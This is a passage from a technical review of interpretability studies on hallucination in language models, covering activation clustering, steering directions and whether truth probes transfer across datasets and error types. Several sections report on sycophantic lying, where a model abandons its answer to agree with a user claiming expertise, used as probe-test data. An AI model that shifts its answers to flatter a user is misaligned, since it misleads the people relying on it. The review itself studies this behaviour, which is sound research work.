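The ablation most relevant to the claim of sharing replaced the intersection of the two lists of heads with their union. Performance dropped substantially, which Wang and colleagues take as confirmation that only the common heads should be edited. But the union contains more heads; two lists of 100 with 30 in common have a union of 170, so the edit adds nearly six times as many vectors. If $\alpha$ stays the same, the total shift is much larger, and they found in their sensitivity analysis that too many heads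 or too large an $\alpha$ reduces performance. A fair comparison would edit the same number of heads with the same total strength in both conditions.

None of the ablations removes the clustering step. Wang and colleagues could have replaced it with the difference between the average activations for truthful and hallucinated answers, pooled over both datasets. They could also have estimated one direction from each dataset and added the two together in the same heads. If SPACE beat that sum at equal strength, the merged direction would have captured something that the separate directions lack. Otherwise, a shared direction would not be needed to explain the joint gain.

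A more direct test would be to learn a direction from TruthfulQA alone, within the heads that SPACE selects, and measure its effect on PDTB, then repeat this with the datasets swapped. The test would also need a second dataset for each type of hallucination, because with only one per type, the shared signal could just be the form of a correct answer.

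## What clustering has found in other models' activations

The SPACE study clustered its factuality and faithfulness examples separately, so its clusters could not show whether the two types mix. Other researchers have clustered activations without first sorting them by type. The resulting clusters are evidence about hallucination only if they don't just reflect the prompts, layers or words that accompany it.

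### Clusters that follow the prompt

Akarlar clustered the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B at the last token of each prompt, before the model generated anything. The 61 prompts came from six categories: 14 factual statements to complete, 14 false premises, 22 invented entities, 3 common misconceptions, 4 questions that need several steps and 4 calculations. Akarlar used PCA to reduce each activation from 1,536 numbers to 20, then ran k-means. A Gaussian mixture model, which fits a normal distribution to each group, gave similar results.

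Membership in five clusters explained 55% of the variance in each prompt's hallucination rate over 20 continuations. The clusters had a silhouette coefficient of 0.26, so they were not sharply separated. A value near 0 means that clusters overlap, and 1 means that they lie far apart.

The 55% is somewhat inflated because Akarlar tried two to six clusters and chose the number that explained the most variance, which was five. Six clusters had a better silhouette coefficient (0.31) but explained only 40% of the variance. Akarlar also chose the layer where a probe best predicted the hallucination rate.

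| Akarlar's name for the cluster | Prompts | Average hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 6 factual | 7% |
| Computation | 4 calculations | 9% |
| Reasoning | 8 factual, 4 multi-step, 2 invented entities, 1 misconception | 30% |
| Saddle | 13 false premises | 46% |
| Narrative | 20 invented entities, 2 misconceptions, 1 false premise | 83% |

The name "saddle" refers to a boundary between correct and hallucinated answers, because 12 of the 13 prompts in that cluster produced both. (Akarlar's summary counts 13 such false-premise prompts in total, but the full list of results contains only 12.)

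These clusters largely reproduce the prompt categories. Of the 61 prompts, 51 belong to the most common category in their cluster. The categories also predict hallucination better than the clusters do. The six categories explain 75% of the variance in the hallucination rate, as calculated from Akarlar's results for each prompt.

The activations predicted little within a category. A linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual rates across all prompts, but −0.05 among invented entities, −0.20 among false premises and 0.45 among factual prompts. The 0.45 could be chance, since there were only 14 factual prompts. Akarlar then pooled the factual and false-premise prompts, found a correlation of 0.43, and took this as a sign that some signal remains after partly controlling for category. But these two categories have average rates of 23% and 50%, so predicting each prompt's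 category average would give a correlation of 0.47.

The probe may therefore have learned to recognise kinds of prompt, some of which lead to more hallucinations than others. It already reached a correlation of 0.62 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing. The "retrieval" cluster also seems to reflect the prompts' wording. Its size, average hallucination rate and spread match those of the six prompts that ask for a US president by number. Only 2 of the 120 continuations of these prompts were correct, and 109 contained neither a right nor a wrong answer from Akarlar's lists, so the cluster's low hallucination rate doesn't show that the model retrieved the facts.

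Akarlar prefers a different interpretation, in which the prompt commits the model to one of a few internal regimes, each with its own risk of hallucination. True prompts with the same sentence structure could help decide between the two interpretations. If "Since the Amazon River flows through South America," falls into the same cluster as the false version with "Europe", the cluster reflects the sentence structure rather than the false premise.

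In a separate experiment, Akarlar used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. On eight prompts that produced both correct and hallucinated answers, patching in an activation from a correct run corrected up to 33% of hallucinated continuations, compared with 10% when the continuation was regenerated without patching. Patching in an activation from a hallucinated run corrupted up to 88% of correct continuations. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is easy to trigger but hard to correct.

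The 88% should instead be compared with how often these prompts lead to hallucinations without any patching. Akarlar doesn't report this rate for the eight prompts, but it was 55% across all 27 prompts with mixed answers. The rate of spoiled answers ranged from 54% to 88% across layers, so much of the asymmetry may come from the prompts. Akarlar also replaced the whole activation each time, so the experiment can't show which directions mattered.

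### Clusters that follow the layer

In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) clustered activations from models' answers. They built FalseCite, a set of 82,000 false claims, and paired the claims with invented citations. Random citations raised the hallucination rate of Falcon-7B, an open model, from 62% to 78%. GPT-4.1, another language model, judged which answers were hallucinated.

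Each vector in their analysis represents one layer for one answer. For a hallucinated answer, they kept the five layers whose attention patterns correlated best with the words GPT-4.1 had marked as hallucinated. For the other answers, they kept all 32 layers. They reduced the vectors to 100 dimensions with PCA and ran k-means.

Mao and colleagues chose the number of clusters that minimised the average distance between each cluster's hallucination rate and 0% or 100%, whichever was nearer. This rule favours many small clusters, since the distance for a cluster with a single vector is always zero. Even so, they saw no obvious pattern in the result. The vectors formed a horn shape that followed the order of the layers, both for hallucinated answers and for other answers.

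Two clusters had a slightly higher hallucination rate, but the uneven choice of layers could have caused this. If half of the answers are hallucinated, the hallucinated ones supply only 5 of every 37 vectors, or 14%. But if the selection always includes the last layer, they supply half of the vectors from that layer. A cluster of last-layer vectors would then have a higher hallucination rate, even if the activations for the two kinds of answer were identical. Using the same layers for every answer, and clustering each layer separately, would avoid the problem.

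Mao and colleagues describe two types of hallucination, one in which the model keeps relying on the fake citation and one in which it invents supporting content. They don't compare the clusters with these types.

### Types defined by clusters of words

Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, starts with clusters of words and defines three types of hallucination by how they relate to those clusters. In center-drift, a weak context leads the model to produce generic words that don't belong to any particular cluster. In wrong-well convergence, the model settles on a coherent topic that doesn't fit the context. In a coverage gap, the prompt combines ideas so unusual that no cluster fits.

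Korun used k-means to group the words of 11 models into 40 clusters, based on the fixed vectors that represent words before the first layer. On average, words had a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the centre of their own cluster and 0.29 with the other centres. K-means assigns each word to the nearest centre, so such a gap would appear even in data without groups, although Korun takes it as evidence that the clusters are real. When Korun compared words with each other instead of with the centres, the gap was weaker and often not significant.

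In *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026), Korun wrote 15 prompts for each type and ran GPT-2 Small on them. "It is" was meant to cause center-drift, "The bank announced record levels of" wrong-well convergence, and "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene" a coverage gap. Many continuations of "It is" have no clear truth value, and Korun did not check whether the outputs were hallucinated, so the types classify the prompts rather than observed hallucinations.

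Korun repeated the experiment 20 times with different random seeds. In 19 of the 20 runs, last-layer activations had smaller norms after coverage-gap prompts than after the other prompts, but the difference was significant in at most four runs. Center-drift and wrong-well prompts did not separate.

Each prompt produced 60 tokens, and tests that treated these tokens as independent gave significant results 4 to 16 times as often as tests that used one average per prompt. Tokens from the same answer resemble each other, so treating them as independent overstates the evidence. Clustering individual tokens has the same problem.

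### Whitening and the choice of prompts

Another difficulty was that GPT-2's last-layer activations all point in nearly the same direction. For all three types, the average cosine similarity to the nearest cluster centre was about 0.993. Sixteen directions contain 98% of the variance, so the remaining directions barely affect the cosine. Korun addressed this problem in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026).

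Whitening subtracts the mean activation, expresses the remainder in the principal directions, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another, and two activations differ by $(1, 0.2)$. After whitening they differ by $(0.1, 2)$, so most of the difference is now along the second axis. Whitening makes small but consistent differences visible, but it also amplifies noise in the same directions.

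Korun fitted the whitening to about 2,400 activations from ordinary prompts, kept 256 directions, and grouped the whitened activations into 40 clusters. Korun then ran 30 prompts for each type of hallucination and measured each new activation's highest cosine similarity to any cluster centre. The averages were 0.180 for wrong-well prompts, 0.172 for center-drift and 0.168 for coverage gaps, the order Korun had predicted.

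The separation was modest. Wrong-well and coverage-gap prompts differed significantly in 8 of 20 runs after correction for multiple comparisons. In a typical run, a random wrong-well prompt scored higher than a random coverage-gap prompt about two-thirds of the time. Center-drift differed from wrong-well in three runs and from coverage gaps in one. Korun suggests GPT-2 Small is too small to represent the difference between center-drift and wrong-well. Korun predicts a wider gap in larger models but has not tested any.

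A different measure had looked much better with the original 15 prompts per type. It used entropy to describe how evenly an activation's similarity was spread over the 40 centres, and it separated center-drift from coverage gaps in 13 of 20 runs. After Korun added 15 new prompts per type, it separated them in only one run. The 20 runs had varied the generated text but reused the same prompts, so their agreement was no evidence that the result would hold for other prompts. The surviving result, that wrong-well prompts scored above coverage-gap prompts in all 20 runs, has the same limitation because every run used the same 30 prompts per type.

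Korun also divided the principal directions into six bands by variance and repeated the analysis in each. This "spectral" analysis is a form of PCA and uses no graph Laplacian. No band separated center-drift from wrong-well. In the highest-variance band, the entropy measure separated wrong-well from coverage-gap prompts in all 20 runs, but Korun attributes this to the choice of prompts. Entropy aside, these two types differed most consistently in the lowest-variance band, where the difference was significant in 16 of 20 runs. That band contains less than 0.1% of the variance, so if this difference is real, a subspace built from the highest-variance directions would miss it. But Korun ran this analysis only on the 15 prompts per type that had produced the misleading entropy result. The coverage-gap prompts also contain rare and invented words, which could change the activations whether or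 not the model hallucinates.

### A subspace for each cluster

*Nullu* removes the same subspace from a vision-language model for every image. Cheraghian, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Editing*, argue that errors about objects, attributes and relations lie along different, partly overlapping directions, so different images need different edits. They used a language model to insert such errors into truthful captions. They then computed the difference vectors, averaged them over tokens and layers, grouped them with k-means, and used SVD to find a subspace for each cluster.

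For a new image, they run the model twice, once normally and once with 70% of the image's important regions masked. They project the change in activations onto each cluster's subspace, and a longer projection gives that subspace a larger weight $\beta_k$. The weights add up to 1. If the columns of $V_k$ are the directions for cluster $k$, the edited activation is

$$h' = \Big(I - \sum_k \beta_k V_kV_k^{\top}\Big)h$$

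The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an absent object on the CHAIR test.

| Model | Unedited | *Nullu* | Clustered subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20.4 | 15.2 | 14.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.4 | 21.4 | 21.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 22.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the single subspace. The clusters add 0.4 to 0.6 points, which is no more than the standard deviations that Cheraghian and colleagues report for *Nullu* (0.6 to 1.2). The gain is clearer when they count objects instead of captions. The percentage of objects mentioned by LLaVA-1.5 that were absent from the image fell from 5.30% to 4.92%, with standard deviations of 0.05 or less.

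A real gain would still not show that the clusters are distinct types. With seven equally weighted clusters, the formula completely removes a direction that lies in all seven subspaces, but a direction that lies in only one and is perpendicular to the others keeps six-sevenths of its strength. So if the weights are nearly equal, the method mainly removes what the clusters share, much as removing a single subspace would. Cheraghian and colleagues report neither the weights nor the overlap between the subspaces.

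With more directions per cluster, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned absent objects in fewer captions (16.2% with one direction, 14.6% with four and 11.3% with 64), but its captions also became less similar to human-written ones. Cheraghian and colleagues chose the number of clusters by caption scores on training images, which gave seven for LLaVA-1.5, eleven for MiniGPT-4 and five for mPLUG-Owl2. They could separate the effect of the clusters from the effect of a more flexible edit by repeating the procedure with the difference vectors assigned to random groups of the same sizes. They also don't check whether the clusters match the three kinds of error they inserted.

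### Groups learned by a detector

The same question arises for a hallucination detector that Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *FLaG*. It combines activations with the answer's length and statistics about the probabilities of its tokens, and converts them into a vector $r$. Each of 64 groups has a reference vector and its own linear score $s_g$. The cosine between $r$ and the reference vectors determines the group weights $\pi_g$, and the detector computes

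$$s = \log\sum_{g=1}^{64}\pi_g e^{s_g}$$

where a higher $s$ means that the answer is more likely to be truthful. Training adjusts the reference vectors and the scores together, using truth labels. The groups therefore form wherever they help the detector, whereas k-means would place them without seeing the labels.

Ye and colleagues measured how often the detector scored a random truthful answer above a random hallucinated one. For Llama-3-8B's answers on four datasets, it did so 74% to 80% of the time. With a single group, the figures were 3 to 5 percentage points lower. The detector did slightly worse with 128 groups than with 64, the number the team had chosen using validation data.

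Ye and colleagues attribute the gain to distinct mechanisms of hallucination, but several linear scores can fit a curved boundary better than one can, even if there is only one mechanism. Ye and colleagues also prove that the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to $K^{-1/d}$, where $K$ is the number of groups and $d$ is the length of $r$. Their proof covers the space of possible vectors with small regions and gives each a constant score, so the regions need not correspond to mechanisms. With $d = 4096$, halving this bound would take $2^{4096}$ times as many groups, so the bound can't explain the gain from using 64.

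To interpret the groups, Ye and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, to summarise the error patterns among the TruthfulQA answers in each. For the four main groups, it described errors such as invented history, outdated knowledge, logical contradictions and agreement with the user's mistakes. However, it could probably have described patterns in random groups too. A stricter test would have people label the answers without knowing the groups, then compare their labels with the groups.

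### Algorithms and labels compared

| Study | What the researchers grouped | Method | How they set the number of groups | Comparison with types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akarlar | Activations at the end of prompts | K-means and Gaussian mixture | Variance in hallucination rate explained | Six prompt categories, set in advance |
| Mao and colleagues | Activations from answers, by layer | K-means | Hallucination rates near 0% or 100% | None |
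| Korun | Word vectors, later activations from ordinary text | K-means | Fixed at 40 | Three kinds of prompt, with unlabelled outputs |
| Cheraghian and colleagues | Difference vectors from captions | K-means | Caption scores | None |
| Ye and colleagues | Activations and token statistics | Groups trained with the detector | Detection accuracy on validation data | Names from a language model, added afterwards |

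None of these studies uses spectral clustering, so they provide no evidence about what it would find. They also can't rule out a shared subspace, because k-means may split a single subspace into several clusters.

Only Akarlar compares clusters with categories defined independently of them, and those categories describe prompts, not errors in the answers. None of the studies tests whether factuality and faithfulness hallucinations fall into the same groups. Mao and colleagues study only factual errors, and Cheraghian and colleagues study only captions that misdescribe an image. Ye and colleagues have suitable data, since two of their four datasets supply a passage with each question, but they train a separate detector on each. A single detector trained on all four could show whether both types of error fall into the same groups, as long as the datasets' different question formats don't determine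 the groups instead.

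## Evidence for and against directions common to several types

A more direct way to look for a shared signal is to train a detector on one type of error and test it on another. Researchers have done this for many kinds of false answer, mostly within the factuality class. Some report one direction that works almost everywhere, while others report a separate direction for each task. They disagree partly because they compare the directions differently.

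### The transfer test

A researcher trains a linear probe on activations from one dataset, the source, and applies it unchanged to answers from another, the target. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random hallucinated answer gets a higher probe score than a random truthful one. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score truthful answers higher than hallucinated ones.

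The transferred probe's score needs to be compared with that of a probe trained on the target itself. If the transferred probe scores 0.70 and the target's own probe scores 0.90, half of the signal above chance (0.50) has transferred. If both score 0.70, all of it has transferred.

Accuracy can fall even when the AUROC does not, because accuracy depends on a threshold. Suppose a probe gives truthful answers a score of 0 and hallucinated ones a score of 2 on the source, with the threshold at 1. If the scores on the target are 5 and 7, the probe still ranks every pair correctly, but it labels all the answers "hallucinated".

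Misplaced thresholds occur in practice. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on six question-answering datasets and tested them on a seventh, aiming to accept at most 30% of wrong answers. On average, the probes accepted 34% of the wrong answers and 52% of the correct ones. With thresholds from conformal prediction, a standard method for controlling error rates, they accepted 25% of the wrong answers and 56% of the correct ones. A stricter threshold on a single probe lowers both percentages, so for one average to fall while the other rose, the original thresholds must have been too strict on some datasets and too lax on others. A more cautious version of the method accepted only 9% of the wrong answers, but only 24% of the correct ones.

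### Why cosine similarity can mislead

Many researchers compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. A low cosine is reliable evidence that the probes use different signals only if the numbers in an activation vary independently and by similar amounts.

Suppose the first two numbers in a toy model's activations have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. A factuality probe with weights $(1, 0)$ and a faithfulness probe with weights $(0, 1)$ have a cosine of 0, but their scores have a correlation of 0.9, so each probe will work on the other's data. Probes with a high cosine can also give opposing scores. The weights $(0.1, 1)$ and $(-0.1, 1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but if the two numbers are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 30 and 1, the first number dominates both scores with opposite signs, and the scores have a correlation of −0.8.

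Ying and colleagues correct for this by including the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the target's activations:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This measure, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. In the two toy examples, it is 0.9 and −0.8. Across pairs of datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, it explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the plain cosine explained 56%.

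The 98% is less surprising than it looks because the target's own probe separates true from false almost perfectly in these data (AUROC above 0.95), so its scores nearly match the labels. A second probe whose scores agree with them will also classify well. The measure therefore comes close to restating the transfer result, and it requires labelled target data to train the target's probe. But the comparison does show how unreliable the plain cosine is, since the cosine explained as little as 1% of the variation in Ying and colleagues' simulations.

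Azizian and colleagues base their claim that the directions are orthogonal on the plain cosine. Most pairs of their probes had cosines below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal. But in Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.013, so even a cosine of 0.3 would show considerable similarity. The cosine also explained only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC the probes lost in transfer, yet Azizian and colleagues treat the low cosines as the cause of the loss.

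They support this claim with sparse probes, which use only a few of the numbers in an activation. Probes for most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of these numbers. Correlations between the numbers also weaken this evidence. When two numbers carry nearly the same information, the training penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and small differences between datasets can decide which one stays. Two sparse probes may therefore share no numbers and still make the same predictions.

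Sampling error also lowers the cosine. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) estimated a direction for each of three multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge, which contains science questions; the high-school biology exam questions from MMLU; and TruthfulQA. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the correct one, then averaged these differences over up to 50 questions per test. The highest cosine between any two tests' directions was 0.31, and they conclude that models have separate subspaces for different kinds of correctness.

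Even two estimates of the same direction would not have a cosine of 1. If each of the $d$ numbers in a difference has a standard deviation of about $\sigma$, averaging over $N$ questions leaves a random error whose squared length is about $d\sigma^2/N$. Armstrong and colleagues report the length of the average difference divided by $\sigma$, which they call the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Two estimates from separate sets of $N$ questions should therefore have a cosine of about

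$$1 - \frac{d}{N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2}$$

The fourth column of the table applies this formula to their ARC-Challenge directions, with $N = 50$.

| Model | Numbers per activation | SNR | Expected cosine between two ARC estimates | Highest cosine between two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 8.1 | 0.38 | below 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 9.0 | 0.62 | below 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 10.1 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
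| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 14.9 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 11.2 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Armstrong and colleagues describe Llama-3.1-8B as the model with the cleanest separation, but it also has the noisiest estimates relative to its size. If the other tests' directions are about as noisy as ARC's, the cosines of 0.30 in Gemma and 0.31 in Qwen-2.5-7B would be roughly 0.5 without noise. The biology direction is probably noisier still, because it comes from a validation set of only 10 to 30 questions.

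Their own transfer results include a clear case where a low cosine was misleading. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16. Yet the ARC direction raised biology accuracy by 20.4 percentage points over a baseline that picks the model's most probable answer, while the direction estimated from biology questions gave no improvement. So the low cosine probably reflects a poor estimate of the biology direction rather than a separate biology signal.

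A direction can also be easy to reproduce but have little to do with truth. When Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the activation for an empty answer instead of the wrong answers, the SNR rose to between 27 and 60. But in the three smallest models, the resulting directions had only 26% to 35% accuracy on four-option ARC questions, compared with 45% to 67% for the original directions. The new directions captured the change that occurs when the prompt contains any answer at all. Two types of hallucination would probably share this direction, so a high cosine between them would not be evidence of a shared hallucination direction.

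### Which errors share a detector

Two studies from 2024 disagree about whether models encode truthfulness in a single way. *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, by Orgad and colleagues, concluded that models encode several notions of truthfulness. As Armstrong and colleagues recount, the study found that error detectors transfer between similar tasks but fail across different ones. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* argued for a single boundary between true and false. According to Ying and colleagues, probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on new data, but probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well.

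Azizian and colleagues then tested whether probes transferred between seven datasets in three models. The probes had to predict whether the model's own answer was correct, as judged by another language model. They transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, called TriviaQA, Natural Questions (NQ) and SimpleQA, but did not transfer well to or from biology questions or two sets of mathematical problems. In a plot of the activations, most tasks formed clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small compared with the difference between tasks.

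The transfer between TriviaQA and NQ, whose probes had a cosine similarity above 0.7, may bear directly on whether factuality and faithfulness errors share a direction. NQ tests what the model remembers. Azizian and colleagues introduce TriviaQA as a reading-comprehension dataset with a supporting text, but later group it with tests of factual recall. If the model saw the texts, the transfer is between faithfulness and factuality. If it did not, both datasets test factuality. SQuAD, their other reading-comprehension dataset, would make a clearer comparison, but they place it in neither the group that transfers nor the group that doesn't. Their labels also record whether an answer is correct, not whether it follows from the passage, although the two usually coincide in reading comprehension.

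Within factuality, transfer depends heavily on the test. The next table shows how Armstrong and colleagues' ARC direction changed accuracy on other tests, in percentage points relative to choosing the most probable answer. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible ending to a short passage.

| Test | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (source) | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
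| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, with its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

In Gemma and Llama, the direction from science questions works as well on world history as on science, so it isn't specific to one subject. On TruthfulQA, it gives only 12% to 34% of the gain from TruthfulQA's own direction. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the gap to a separate sense of truthfulness, namely whether the model avoids overconfident answers. TruthfulQA's correct answers often deny a popular belief, so a simpler explanation may be that its direction partly reflects denials or cautious wording.

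The losses on HellaSwag are weak evidence of a reversed signal, because HellaSwag's own direction also did badly. It lowered accuracy by 16.4 points in Llama and 4.7 in Gemma, and raised it by only about 6 in Qwen. So more than half of Llama's 26.7-point loss would have occurred without any transfer between tasks.

ARC, MMLU and TruthfulQA all test factuality. If their directions differ this much, a difference between one factuality dataset and one faithfulness dataset is no evidence that the two types are separate. Researchers need to compare transfer between types with transfer between datasets of the same type.

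The ARC direction also failed when the model wrote its own answers. Armstrong and colleagues had a model generate five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the direction to choose one. The chosen answers were correct 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answers and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. They attribute this to format, because the ARC answers were short phrases and the generated ones were often full sentences. Whatever the cause, the failure matters here because hallucinations are text the model generates, while many published directions come from ready-made answers.

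Ying and colleagues found much broader transfer among five kinds of true and false statements: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional (such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*) and ethical. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. Gemini-3-Pro, a language model, wrote all but the ethical statements, so the probes might have learned how Gemini writes falsehoods. But that is less likely to be the whole explanation, because probes also transferred to and from the ethical statements, which come from an older dataset.

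The same probes did only slightly better than chance on sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Ying and colleagues recorded a model's answers to science and mathematics questions. They then added a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer, and collected cases where the model switched to that answer. In these cases the model follows the prompt instead of its original answer, as Bi and colleagues' altered-fact questions required. The result suggests that a detector for ordinary factual errors may miss errors caused by relying too heavily on the prompt.

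A second failure to transfer depends on how Ying and colleagues chose the labels. They asked the model to play a dishonest person, and counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of statement, so it would score about 0.72 with its sign reversed. The probe may have learned to recognise literal truth, which was labelled as lying in this dataset. If so, the low score reflects a shared direction with the opposite sign rather than a failure to transfer.

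Training can also change how much two kinds of error have in common. Probes trained on factual statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B, which has only learned to continue text, and 0.62 in the chat version, which was trained further. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation between the two kinds of error could explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but chat training changes many things at once, and the separation could just as well be a side effect.

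Results also depend on the layer and the instructions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later ones for reasoning tasks. Instructing the model to judge correctness changed both the directions and how well they transferred. Two types of hallucination might therefore seem unrelated at one layer and similar at another. A fair comparison should cover many layers and use the same instructions for both types. Among the studies above, Azizian and colleagues' main results come from the last layer, Armstrong and colleagues chose layers a little past the middle, and Ying and colleagues used layer 33 of 80.

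### What training on many types can find

A direction that works for two types may exist even when probes trained on one type fail on the other, because training on one type doesn't favor a shared direction over one that works only on that type's data. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets, including the sycophantic and role-played lies, and it did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe.

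Azizian and colleagues got a similar result but drew the opposite conclusion. A probe trained on all seven of their datasets was only slightly worse than a separate probe for each, and adding up the weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well. They argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with each other in the sum, so the directions must be nearly orthogonal. But overlapping directions interfere only if they point in opposing ways, and otherwise reinforce each other, so the result doesn't distinguish a shared signal from seven separate ones.

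Testing on a dataset left out of training is more informative. When Azizian and colleagues trained a detector on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, the AUROC fell substantially in every domain. A more flexible detector, which sent each answer to some of 16 small networks, did no better. They also built a probe for each dataset from a weighted sum of the probes for the other six, using that dataset's own labels to set the weights. The combined probe still performed worse than one trained directly on the dataset, so at least part of the useful signal lay outside the span of the other six probes.

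These results do not contradict the 2024 hyperplane study, which used more than 40 datasets. With only six training datasets, several of them on similar topics, too many directions may work on all the training data but fail elsewhere. Training on more datasets rules out more of these directions, but it also makes the training data more likely to include something close to the test data. Success after training on 40 datasets therefore doesn't establish that the direction would work for an entirely new kind of error.

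Ying and colleagues looked for general and specific directions separately. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first five probes, whose directions were all perpendicular to each other, were accurate across domains. The first scored from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test about insider trading. After removing these directions and others that several domains shared, they trained probes on single domains. Each was still accurate on its own domain but close to chance on the others.

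The specific directions are good evidence that no single direction contains everything the model represents about truth. The general ones are harder to interpret, because a pooled probe can work by adding up perpendicular directions from different domains. If each domain has several directions, the procedure can produce several such sums. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones.

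Another experiment avoids part of this problem. Ying and colleagues used LEACE, a method that removes all linear information about a label, to erase one kind of truth from the activations. New probes trained on the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but they transferred to only some of the remaining kinds, and the pattern depended on which kind had been erased. These results suggest that some directions are common to only a few kinds of truth. If all kinds relied on one common direction, erasing it should have damaged transfer between all of them, and if every direction were specific to one kind, the erasure should not have affected the others.

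### Obvious and elusive errors

The transfer studies mostly compare factual errors with each other. *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two kinds of faithfulness error in vision-language models, obvious and elusive. Forty volunteers had 15 seconds to find the wrong word in a short description of an image. An error counted as obvious if at least four of five volunteers found it, and as elusive if two or fewer did, or if three did but slowly. The dataset contains 351 obvious errors, 219 elusive ones and 689 correct descriptions.

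For each of two kinds of error, Pang and colleagues subtracted the average activation for correct descriptions from the average for incorrect ones. The cosine between the two resulting directions was relatively low in early layers and rose steadily with depth. The researchers suggest that both kinds of error use partly similar representations in the deeper layers.

Two features of the experiment could produce some of this similarity. Both directions are calculated by subtracting the same average for correct descriptions, so any sampling error in that average appears in both. The model also had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain" when asked whether the description matched the image. The activations in later layers may increasingly reflect this answer, whatever kind of error the description contains.

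Pang and colleagues then removed one direction at a time from all layers. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the average probability of a wrong answer on incorrect descriptions. The last column gives the change in the probability of a correct answer on correct descriptions.

| Model | Direction removed | Obvious errors | Elusive errors | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
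| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Obvious | −32.1 | −25.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Elusive | −19.6 | −16.7 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Obvious | −8.1 | −4.8 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Elusive | −17.4 | −15.1 | −1.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Obvious | −35.3 | −26.6 | +1.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Elusive | −17.5 | −19.4 | −3.3 |

Removing either direction reduced both kinds of error in all three models. This transfer under intervention is better evidence of a common direction than the cosine similarity. The last column also rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the edit just makes the model say "No" more often. But in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, most of the improvement on incorrect descriptions came from "Uncertain" answers. Removing the obvious direction raised the probability of "Uncertain" on obvious errors by 26.3 points, and the probability of a correct answer by only 5.8.

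At the strengths Pang and colleagues selected, one direction worked better on both kinds of error in every model. It was the obvious direction in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA, and the elusive direction in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This contradicts their claim that each direction works best on its own kind of error. There is still weaker evidence of specificity, because for each point by which the obvious direction reduced obvious errors, it reduced elusive errors by 0.6 to 0.8 points, while the elusive direction reduced them by 0.9 to 1.1 points. This ratio was higher for the elusive direction in all three models, but the test sets contain only about 88 obvious and 55 elusive errors.

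Pang and colleagues also searched for the most effective position separately for each direction, so the two directions came from different layers or tokens. Part of the difference could come from position rather than from the kind of error. A mixture of the two directions worked better than either alone. This could mean that each kind of error needs its own direction, but it would also happen if both were noisy estimates of the same direction, because averaging reduces noise.

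### Overlap between other behaviours

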